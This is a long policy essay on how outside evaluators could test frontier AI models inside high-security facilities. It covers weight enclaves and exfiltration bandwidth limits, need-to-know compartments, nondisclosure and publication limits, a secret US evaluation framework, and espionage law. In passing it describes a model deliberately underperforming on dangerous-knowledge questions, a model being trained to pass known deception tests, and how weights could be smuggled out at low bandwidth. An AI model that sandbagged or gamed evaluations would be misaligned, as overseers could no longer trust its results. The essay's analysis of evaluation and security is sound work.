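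A spy with good equipment can also sometimes work out what a computer is processing from the faint radio signals it gives off and small changes in the power it draws. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include radio shielding and a conditioned power supply. The SL5 version uses only wired connections and keeps wireless devices, cameras and microphones outside.

These precautions make sense for papers, conversations and screens, but their value for model weights varies. Soundproofing does almost nothing to protect weights, which are far too large to read aloud. It does more to protect a developer's training methods. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, described these as much harder to secure because a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Radio shielding matters mainly for protecting encryption keys. A weak signal would take far too long to carry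 the weights, but it could carry a key, and someone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to read it. The ban on devices is probably the most useful rule, because a pocket-sized drive can hold an entire model.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that a developer may need only some of ICD 705, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. They think the directive may need an update for AI.

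The chips that run the model need protection too, which adds to the expense of secure rooms for people. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that full-scale data centres at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. It argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. Evaluators wouldn't need anything so large. As a first step, IFP wants small government pilot sites that can run finished models but cannot train new ones from scratch. It intends them for other uses, such as testing security technology and securing a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. But evaluators also mostly run finished models, so a few shared sites of this kind might serve them better than a separate room at every developer.

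### Red Zones and weight enclaves

Under the draft SL5 standard, a developer would put all its sensitive work in Red Zones, which follow the construction rules of ICD 705. Everything else is a Black Zone, with no network path to protected information. The Red Zone network is not connected to the internet. Weight enclaves inside that network use shielded racks to hold the weights and every system that touches them directly.

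An enclave has to stay within one building, but the Red Zones around it can be far apart. A developer could have a Red Zone in a San Francisco office and connect it to a distant data centre through encrypted links. This solves a problem Thiergart raised in her talk, that the best engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. It could also help with evaluators, who might not want to move either.

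People enter a Red Zone through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. A custodian with the highest private vetting level escorts each visitor and logs everything the visitor does. An evaluator who worked eight-hour days for six weeks would take up 240 hours of custodian time, or 480 if the room would otherwise be empty, because custodians must be there in pairs. Custodians would be scarce and expensive, so a developer might run out of them before it ran out of rooms.

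The draft differs most from the government system in letting the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the room. This is quick, and a developer has a strong interest in protecting its weights. But IFP points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its systems, so it may settle for less protection than the public would want. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification among their open questions. They are right to doubt it, because DCSA finds many problems even at sites that know an outside inspector is coming.

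An outside accreditor would also be better for evaluators. When one agency has cleared a contractor, other agencies don't normally repeat the process. Under the draft, each developer would use its own judgement to approve its rooms, and an evaluator who had satisfied one developer would have no right to be accepted by another.

All of this is still a plan. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were between SL2 and SL3.

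### What an evaluator could do inside

Suppose a vetted evaluator is at a terminal in a Red Zone with her escort. If she only wants to send prompts and read the answers, she can do so through an interface from outside the weight enclave. She can then analyse the answers with her own code, because the wider network allows experimental code that nobody has fully reviewed, provided it runs in a confined environment.

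An evaluator could find it harder to get her prompts into the building. The draft requires developers to screen all outside data for material that might attack a model, including jailbreak attempts and evaluation data. The system would therefore quarantine her collection of jailbreaks until somebody reviewed it, and the draft doesn't require developers to review more than a sample of what is quarantined. A sensible developer would make an exception for evaluators, but the draft doesn't provide one.

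Fine-tuning and the study of activations have to happen inside the enclave, where the rules are much stricter. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs, and the draft prohibits interactive coding. But someone looking for signs of deception typically writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. She might find something odd in one layer, check the layers on either side, then change the prompts to see whether it goes away. That can take twenty minutes with an interactive tool. If each step needed a fresh review, even a one-day review would stretch it to most of a week.

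She could avoid some of the delay by bringing general tools approved in advance, which would let her change the prompts or the choice of layer without changing the code. (A later section covers remote testing schemes that rely on approved code.) But Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted, and they describe defences against this as a gap in current hardware. More flexible tools make such combinations harder to rule out.

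### How much data can leave

The enclave's hardware also limits how fast data can leave, which protects the weights even if nobody detects the theft attempt. Model weights are very large and most useful results are small, so a low enough limit lets the results through while making theft impractically slow.

For example, one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. It would take about 93 days to leave at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, and about 25 years at 10 kilobits a second.

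Suppose an honest evaluator wants to copy out the model's activations for a million tokens of text. The model in this example has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. That comes to about 3.3 megabytes per token, or about 3.3 terabytes in total, which is more than three times the size of the weights. The limit would therefore delay her longer than it would delay someone stealing the weights.

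| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 25 years |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | 303 days | 83 years |
| The text of those tokens | About 4 megabytes | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |
| One two-byte score per token | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

The last row makes the research possible. An evaluator can run a detector inside the enclave that reads all the activations for a token and gives a single score for how deceptive they look. She then takes only the scores out of the enclave. But she has to know what to measure before she starts, because she can't go back to the raw data at her own desk if the scores look strange a week later.

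The draft leaves developers to choose the limit according to the size of the model and the threat, and lists the right value as an open question. One megabit a second would probably be too fast, because a terabyte of weights could be copied out in 93 days and the attackers considered in the draft can spend years on an operation. A thief could cut the time to about 23 days by first reducing each weight from sixteen bits to four, usually with some loss of quality. Some models are also smaller than a terabyte. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and 300 gigabytes would take 28 days even without this reduction. At 10 kilobits a second, the same file would take more than seven years.

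A lower limit is safer, but all of the enclave's users have to share it. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's chain of thought from its answers before they leave the enclave. That makes sense for ordinary users, who only want the answer, but the chain of thought is part of what Transluce went to OpenAI to read. An evaluator would need either an exemption or a way to study the chain of thought inside the enclave.

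Larger transfers can leave on encrypted drives, which under the draft are meant mainly for moving data between enclaves. A developer is unlikely to let an evaluator take one home, because a drive with room for 3.3 terabytes of activations could also hold the weights.

So the evaluator does her analysis inside, with code that the developer has tested and signed, which means the developer sees each test before it runs. A reviewer who checks that a deception detector's code can't leak the weights also learns what the evaluator thinks deception looks like. The developer could use that knowledge to train the next model to pass. The draft doesn't bar reviewers from sharing an evaluator's code with the people who train the models, but a developer that wanted credible results would have to keep the two groups apart.

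## Need-to-know: what an evaluator may see and may publish

A developer that wants to keep an evaluator's code away from its training staff can apply the need-to-know rule that governments use for classified information. Under this rule, a clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets, and someone must still decide, item by item, which ones her work requires.

### A separate decision for each item

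Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, allows access only to someone who is cleared, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information for an official task. The person holding the information decides whether the requester needs it. If a colonel with a Top Secret clearance asks an engineer for a Top Secret drawing, the engineer should refuse unless the colonel's task requires it.

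For the most sensitive information, governments create a compartment, a named body of information with its own list of members, instead of leaving the decision to the engineer. A new member gets a briefing, signs a further agreement and comes off the list when the work ends. Two people with the same clearance who sit next to each other may belong to different compartments and be forbidden to discuss their work with each other.

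Governments have shared both too little and too much. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to combine what they knew, and it wanted a culture of sharing to replace need-to-know. Agencies shared more widely afterwards. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from embassies around the world. A developer deciding how much to share with a tester faces the same risks: she may never see the fact that would explain her result, or she could leave with far more than her test required.

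### One evaluation, three people

Suppose a developer finds that its model answers questions about dangerous viruses too well, and trains it further until the answers get worse. The developer then asks an outside team whether the knowledge is really gone, and whether a thief could steal the weights and restore it with further training. A biologist asks the model 200 questions. An interpretability researcher, who studies the computations inside models, runs a deception detector on the model's activations. A security auditor looks for ways to steal the weights.

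| Evaluator | Must see | Stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tester | Answers and chains of thought from before and after the extra training, with safeguards reduced | Weights, activations, training methods, security plans |
| Interpretability researcher | The questions, the activations of both checkpoints and the arrangement of the layers | The answer key and grades, most training methods, security plans |
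| Security auditor | Network plans, access logs, the list of custodians and a dummy file as large as the weights | The real weights, the questions and the answers |

The auditor loses almost nothing by this arrangement, because she can test the defences just as well by trying to steal a file of random numbers, and nobody is harmed if she succeeds. Denying the other two access to the answer key also makes sense, because correct answers to those questions would help an attacker.

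But dividing the information between the biologist and the researcher could hide the most important result. Suppose the model gets 40 of the 200 questions wrong after the extra training, and the detector gives high deception scores on 38. If wrong answers and high scores were unrelated, about 8 questions would be on both lists (40 × 38 ÷ 200 = 7.6). If 35 are on both, the model may well be giving wrong answers to questions it could get right. Neither the biologist nor the researcher would notice the overlap, because each has only one of the lists.

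A coordinator could find the overlap from the question numbers, without reading the questions or accessing the weights. Someone would first have to number the questions the same way for everyone and let the coordinator see both lists.

### Requests that nobody planned

Even an overlap of 35 might only mean that the detector reacts to difficulty. To check, the researcher needs material that was not on her original list. She needs equally hard questions on harmless subjects, with the grades, and may also want the examples the developer used in the extra training.

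Need-to-know works best when someone can describe a task in advance. For example, a mechanic who services one engine needs the manual for that engine. But an evaluator is looking for things the developer didn't expect, so neither of them can fully list at the start what the evaluator will need to see.

One answer is to release information in stages. Every evaluator starts with a small package and requests more as results come in, naming the finding behind each request and the smallest item that would settle the question. This leaves a useful record but takes time. If the developer takes two working days to answer each request and a researcher makes six in succession, she loses more than half of the working days in a thirty-day test. The developer could shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand to release certain records automatically when certain results appear.

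Staging doesn't help if the developer refuses the request most likely to embarrass it. An independent arbiter could hear both sides in private and decide. But the arbiter would have to inspect the disputed item to rule properly, and would end up knowing more of the developer's secrets than any single evaluator. That would make the arbiter an attractive target for spies. The ruling might also come after the model's release.

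A simpler remedy is to let evaluators list publicly, in general terms, the requests the developer refused. The researcher still wouldn't get the records she requested, but readers would know how far to trust an evaluation that found no problems. For short tests, it seems better to start with this remedy.

### Methods that people carry in their heads

Compartments protect some secrets better than others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, examines this question for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights might include a new training method, a way of cleaning data or a trick for running a finished model faster.

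Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most language models, is small enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even an enclave limited to 10 kilobits a second would let through a page of notes in under three seconds, and an engineer could also memorize the page and take it out without using the network.

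Defences that rely on the size of the weights therefore do not protect methods. The remaining defence is to limit how many people know a method and how much of it each person knows. Suppose everyone who knows a method has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With ten, it is just under 10%. If the developer also divides the method so that no one knows all of it, a single leak reveals only part of it.

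Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting insights. They list 44 ways an attacker might obtain one. Twenty experts rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers. Employees also reveal information by accident, for example in conference talks. The ratings are expert judgements and not counts of real thefts, but it's hard to see how software controls could stop someone from sharing an insight in conversation.

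A stolen model is ready to run, but a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A rival developer or a large state, however, can use the method to improve several generations of models. One study estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

The study defines five levels of protection for insights, like RAND's levels for weights. Formal compartments begin at the third level. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, these measures would probably disrupt work more than the equivalent rules for weights, because staff carry insights with them wherever they go, while weights stay in one place.

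An outside evaluator's level of access to the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much she learns about the developer's methods. The biologist in the example learns little. The interpretability researcher learns the architecture and might infer some training techniques from the weights. An embedded evaluator who attends meetings and reads training plans may learn the most, even if she has no access to the weights.

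Compartments would restrict the "employee-like access" that Altman promised before any other kind. A developer could preserve most of the value of that access by showing an evaluator everything about one training run and nothing about the others. She could then question the people responsible and trace a problem through their records, but she couldn't describe the company's whole research programme to a rival.

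### Agreements to keep quiet

Compartments limit what an evaluator learns, and nondisclosure agreements limit what she may say about it afterwards. If she breaks a private agreement, the developer can sue her. Federal trade-secret law protects her if she reports a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not if she tells the public. Because it covers only such reports, it may not help her when a model is dangerous but breaks no law.

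The agreements that cleared people sign with the US government have no end date. People with access to sensitive compartmented information also agree to submit anything they write that may touch on it for prepublication review before they show it to a publisher, a journal or even an uncleared co-author. In the standard form, the government promises to respond within 30 working days, or six weeks, which is as long as Transluce's entire stay at OpenAI.

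The leading case on prepublication review is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, although he had signed an agreement to do so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled that he had breached the agreement by skipping the review, and gave the government everything he had earned from the book.

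Later challenges have mostly failed. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials argued that the review system was vague, slow and open to favouritism. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for clearance to publish a book on the American torture of prisoners. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it the next year.

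In 2020, the official reviewing the memoir of John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, told him that she had no further changes to request. The White House then had someone else review it, and the Justice Department sued to stop publication. The judge refused to block the book because copies were already all over the country, and the department dropped the case in 2021. Evaluators can't count on the same outcome, since few of them will have distributed copies of their work before the government objects.

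An evaluator who works only for a developer, and sees nothing classified, stays outside this system. One who helps the government with classified tests might have to submit her later papers on similar subjects. Losing the profits would hardly frighten a scientist, who seldom earns anything from a paper. Losing her clearance would be worse, because she could not test the next model. (Disclosing classified information can also lead to prosecution.)

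### Peer review, replication and warnings

A referee of a paper on a dangerous model wants to see the prompts, the scoring rules and at least some of the model's raw answers. If a confidentiality agreement covers these, the referee has to take the result on trust. A journal could look for referees with the right clearance, but in a small field they might be the author's colleagues.

Replication is harder still, because an unreleased checkpoint may exist for only a few weeks before the developer trains it further. A second team that tests the public model is then testing a different model. For a true replication, the developer would have to keep the old checkpoint and give another team access to it. Few outsiders could insist on this, so it is best to include it in the agreement at the start.

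Warnings to the public must come quickly to be useful. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of federal AI policy, cites the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of prompt disclosure. OpenAI invited METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, to investigate. The two evaluators reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They published their analysis on 26 August, within roughly six weeks of the attack and on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

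This shows that a company under pressure can allow quick publication of findings that embarrass it. But the attack had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A danger that only the evaluator had found would be a harder test of whether a company will allow publication.

Government evaluators can publish too, if their government lets them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British AISI and none found by the American CAISI. A weakness of publishing findings this way is that the developer writes the document.

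Security researchers have dealt with a similar conflict over flaws in ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. An evaluator's agreement could likewise give the developer a fixed period to respond and the right to remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Some flaws in a model might still have no fix after 90 days, and the developer cannot fix a stolen copy. In those cases the evaluator could still report that the flaw exists and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it.

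### The order and its secret framework

The US government now has its own testing system, and very little of it is public. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models.

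The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, and the government can have access for up to thirty days before trusted partners get early access. An earlier draft would have made a 90-day review mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, but Trump rejected it in May.

Under the order, the government keeps its tests secret from most outsiders and promises developers that its testers will respect confidentiality and intellectual property. It may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives independent evaluators no right to see anything, although some have proposed adding independent assessors. An evaluator who worked for both the government and a developer could publish only what both allowed.

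In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. CAISI had still not resumed publishing them in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then the centre had a new name that included "Super Intelligence", and two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

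The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. It wasn't clear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, which matters to the British AISI. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that even much of the industry didn't know the thresholds.

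Participation may also be less voluntary than described. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide, with ninety minutes' notice, and it did not lift the controls until 30 June. A developer aware of this might hesitate to decline an invitation.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Protect Democracy says it wants the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing them, but not the classified tests or thresholds.

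The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them as almost completely redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request as part of an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement. The fullest account of the refusal is on a small news site. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld every record it had found:

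| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. Yet when asked about the framework in August, a White House official told reporters that the government didn't have to "broadcast" it just because it was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified all or part of the document later. The 2009 order on classified information allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document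 by document and with a senior official involved.

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. The judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding, although American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

### What deserves to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep some evaluation findings secret. If an evaluator reports that a new model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, criminals learn which equipment to attack and which model to steal. A Semafor columnist argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what is coming, and that the government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

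Tests also lose value when the companies being tested know what is in them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test for the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. The institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well in the original test, and only one would have earned the top rating. An AI developer could prepare a model for a known test much more easily, by training it on the questions, and might do so by accident if the questions appeared on a website it used for training data.

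The same columnist notes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, because people wouldn't trust the results. The crash test also supports his point, since the institute could publish the rules and the scores and still find the weakness by testing something new. The government can likewise protect an AI test by keeping a fresh set of questions in reserve, without hiding the rules it follows.

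De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, draws on a precedent from export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants it to publish the kinds of capability that bring a model within scope, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She accepts that developers can get around a simple threshold, such as one based on training compute, so officials would have to combine it with other tests and update it.

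Her approach is more convincing than complete secrecy. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a review lasts thirty days or that a developer can appeal. Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide, because a spy could learn from it which organisations have early access to the most capable models. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners of each kind without naming any of them.

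Evaluators especially need the criteria. Protect Democracy points out that people now studying the Hugging Face attack can't tell whether the government tests for the same kind of failure, or whether the fixes they recommend conflict with federal requirements. A small research group might spend its whole budget repeating a classified test, or skip a test because it assumed the NSA had covered it.

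Applying need-to-know consistently would mean separating the parts of the seven pages that could help an attacker from the parts that developers, evaluators and Congress need to do their work. Freedom of information law similarly requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. In its letter, the government said it found no such part.

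## Criminal penalties and whether they would reach model weights

Compartments and confidentiality agreements work best on evaluators who want to keep their access. Governments rely on criminal law for people who no longer care about keeping it.

Suppose two outside evaluators test the same unreleased model. One copies the weights and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. The other tells a newspaper that the model failed a safety test by helping to plan an attack on a power grid, and that the developer intends to release it anyway. She hands over no files and doesn't explain how the attack would work. Most people would want a long sentence for the seller, and many wouldn't want to punish the whistleblower at all, but American law distinguishes between the two much less clearly.

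### The American offences

No single American statute makes it a crime to disclose classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) explains that prosecutors choose from several overlapping laws, depending on what leaked, who received it and what the leaker intended. The main ones are in title 18 of the US Code and in the Atomic Energy Act. Most of them allow a fine as well as a prison sentence.

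| Offence | Act | State of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 793(a) to (c) | Gathering, copying or receiving defence information | Intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Section 793(d) and (e) | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | Wilfulness, plus, for information as opposed to documents, reason to believe that it could be used in those ways | 10 years |
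| Section 793(f) | Letting someone steal or lose it, or not reporting the loss | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss | 10 years |
| Section 794(a) | Giving it to a foreign government, or to its agents or citizens | Intent or reason to believe, as in 793(a) | Life, or death in some cases |
| Section 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowledge and wilfulness | 10 years |
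| Section 1924 | Removing classified documents, as a government employee, contractor or consultant | Knowledge, and intent to keep them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, disclosing or acquiring | Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data (nuclear weapons information that is secret by statute) | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
| Atomic Energy Act, disclosing | Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe that it will be used in those ways | 10 years |
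| Atomic Energy Act, insiders | Disclosing Restricted Data, as a present or former government employee, contractor or licensee | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

Section 793 of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, is the broadest. It never uses the word "classified" because its core dates from the Espionage Act of 1917, before the modern classification system existed. Its list of protected objects includes a "model", which in 1917 presumably meant a physical object such as a scale model of a ship. If weights counted as defence information, an evaluator whose gross negligence let a thief take them would face the same maximum sentence under the section as one who handed them over on purpose.

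A court can impose a death sentence for peacetime spying under section 794 only if the offence led to the death of an American agent, or directly concerned subjects such as nuclear weapons, war plans or another "major element of defense strategy". Prosecutors might argue that a model built for cyberattacks is such an element.

The other two sections in title 18 apply only to classified information. Section 798 (U.S. Code, 2011) could matter to evaluators because a model that is good at cyberattacks may also be good at finding weaknesses in encryption. It could also matter because the head of the NSA, which breaks foreign codes, decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers. Section 1924, *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (U.S. Code, 2023), punishes removing documents, so it doesn't apply to someone who only talks about them. Congress raised the maximum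 sentence under Section 1924 from one year to five in 2018.

The nuclear offences take more account of motive. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who intends to harm the country risks life in prison, and one who only has reason to believe that harm will follow risks ten years. The U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* has a separate offence, punishable only by a fine, for insiders who knowingly tell someone unauthorised, with no need to prove intent or reason to believe that harm will follow. The ten-year nuclear offence requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used against the United States or to help another nation, whereas section 793(d) requires only reason to believe that it *could* be. This difference matters because almost any serious finding about a frontier model could be of some use to someone abroad.

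### What courts have counted as defence information

The Espionage Act doesn't define "relating to the national defense". In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a Soviet agent had paid a naval investigator for reports on Japanese activity on the American west coast. The agent's lawyers argued that the phrase was too vague to enforce. The Supreme Court disagreed and read it broadly, to include the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". It accepted this breadth because the government also had to prove that the accused meant to injure the United States or help another country, or had reason to expect that result.

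*United States v. Heine* (1945) limited what could be prosecuted as espionage. Edmund Heine had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, compiled from magazines, catalogues, World's Fair exhibits, letters from manufacturers and conversations with factory workers. Judge Learned Hand threw out the espionage conviction because the armed services had never tried to withhold any of this information.

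Two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, later faced charges for passing on what officials had told them. The judge in *United States v. Rosen* (2006) ruled that prosecutors had to show that the government held the information closely and that disclosing it could do damage. Because the information was spoken, they also had to show that the lobbyists had acted in bad faith. The government dropped the case in 2009.

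An evaluator with a clearance would probably get less protection than the lobbyists did. According to the Congressional Research Service, another judge of the same court ruled in the 2012 prosecution of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, that he needed only to have had reason to believe the information could do harm. The judge thought a jury could largely infer this from the information being classified when the defendant was trained in handling secrets.

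A frontier model is plainly relevant to national preparedness in *Gorin*'s sense, especially if the armed forces use it. But under *Heine* and *Rosen*, it also matters whether the government has kept the information secret, and for most weights only the company has. A prosecutor could answer that Heine's material was open to anyone willing to collect it, while a developer guards its weights more closely than many agencies guard their files. No court seems to have decided whether a company's secrecy is enough.

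### Why a company's weights are not classified

Classifying the weights would remove most of this doubt, but officials can't classify them merely because a model is dangerous. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classification, one of which is that the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. Weights that a developer trains with its own money on its own machines don't meet this condition. A new rule on who may see them wouldn't change that, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access, and no agency originated the weights.

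A president could quickly rewrite the executive order on classification, but such an order mainly instructs the government's own staff, and it binds contractors because they have agreed to it. The president would need authority from Congress to impose secrecy on a company that has agreed to nothing. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency has such authority over AI research. They expect courts to demand a clear statute under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency to make decisions of great economic or political importance.

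### Ways round the problem

The simplest way to bring model weights under classification is through a government contract. If the Defense Department pays a developer to train a version of its model on secret files, officials can classify the resulting weights because they were produced for the government. The original commercial model remains unclassified company property, even if the two are nearly identical, so a thief could steal most of what matters without taking anything classified.

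A copy in government hands is a weaker basis for classifying the weights. If CAISI installs a developer's model on its own machines, it can classify its test results because it produced them, but it didn't originate the weights. Section 1924 covers information that the government merely "possessed", but only if officials have already determined under a law or executive order that it needs protection, so the same obstacle remains.

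If a developer did agree to classification, every engineer with access to the weights would need a clearance, and the company could hardly go on serving the model to customers from ordinary data centres. Officials might avoid these problems by classifying only a special version, but that would leave the ordinary one outside the criminal law.

Prosecutors could also try to use section 793 if the weights were unclassified. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts tend to defer to the executive on what counts as defence information. The argument would work best against the seller, who knows whom she is helping. It would also be stronger if the government had told the developer in writing that the model mattered to national defence and had asked for restrictions on it. Even then, section 793(d) forbids giving information to a person "not entitled to receive it", and without classification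 there is no official list of who is entitled.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. Violating the order carries up to two years in prison. The inventor can claim compensation for being subject to the order. Mark and Scher trace this power to a law of 1917. But the power depends on a patent application, and nobody patents a file of weights. A developer might apply for a patent on a training method, but could avoid a secrecy order by keeping the method a trade secret instead.

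The remaining option is a new statute, and free speech might be less of an obstacle to one than it first seems. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a dispute over publishing an encryption program, a federal appeals court treated the human-readable source code as speech but declined to extend that to object code. The ruling isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

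Acting quickly is harder if Congress leaves the details to an agency. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

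### Secret from birth

Congress has made private information secret by statute before. Arvin Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information*, describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the wartime atomic bomb project's strict controls and named the protected information Restricted Data. The current law covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is secret as soon as someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. Officials can later declassify the information, and have released a good deal of it.

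In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

Only one court has directly confronted this doctrine, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and published material to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. The government conceded that much of the information was public but said that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had disclosed before. Stopping publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history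 of the Vietnam War. Courts usually read that case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify a prior restraint.

The judge in Wisconsin found that an article about the hydrogen bomb could meet the test and issued an injunction. Having found the contents dangerous, he also seems to have assumed that the magazine had reason to believe the article would injure the country. Zhang and Henderson point out that a court could easily make the same assumption about an AI developer that had publicly warned about its own models.

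No higher court ruled on the injunction, because the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine then ran the article. The secrecy provisions therefore remain in force, supported by one district court decision that does not bind other courts.

Restricted Data may already cover some model weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a model has learned secret weapons information and anyone can extract it, the weights might be secret from the moment the model learned it. They think this is more likely for models with published weights, whose users can remove any filter, than for models that run only on a company's servers. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator tests a model's nuclear knowledge with the safeguards off and it gives a correct answer that isn't public, her notes may contain Restricted Data. Acquiring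 Restricted Data is a crime only if she intends harm, but she would need advice before emailing the notes to a colleague.

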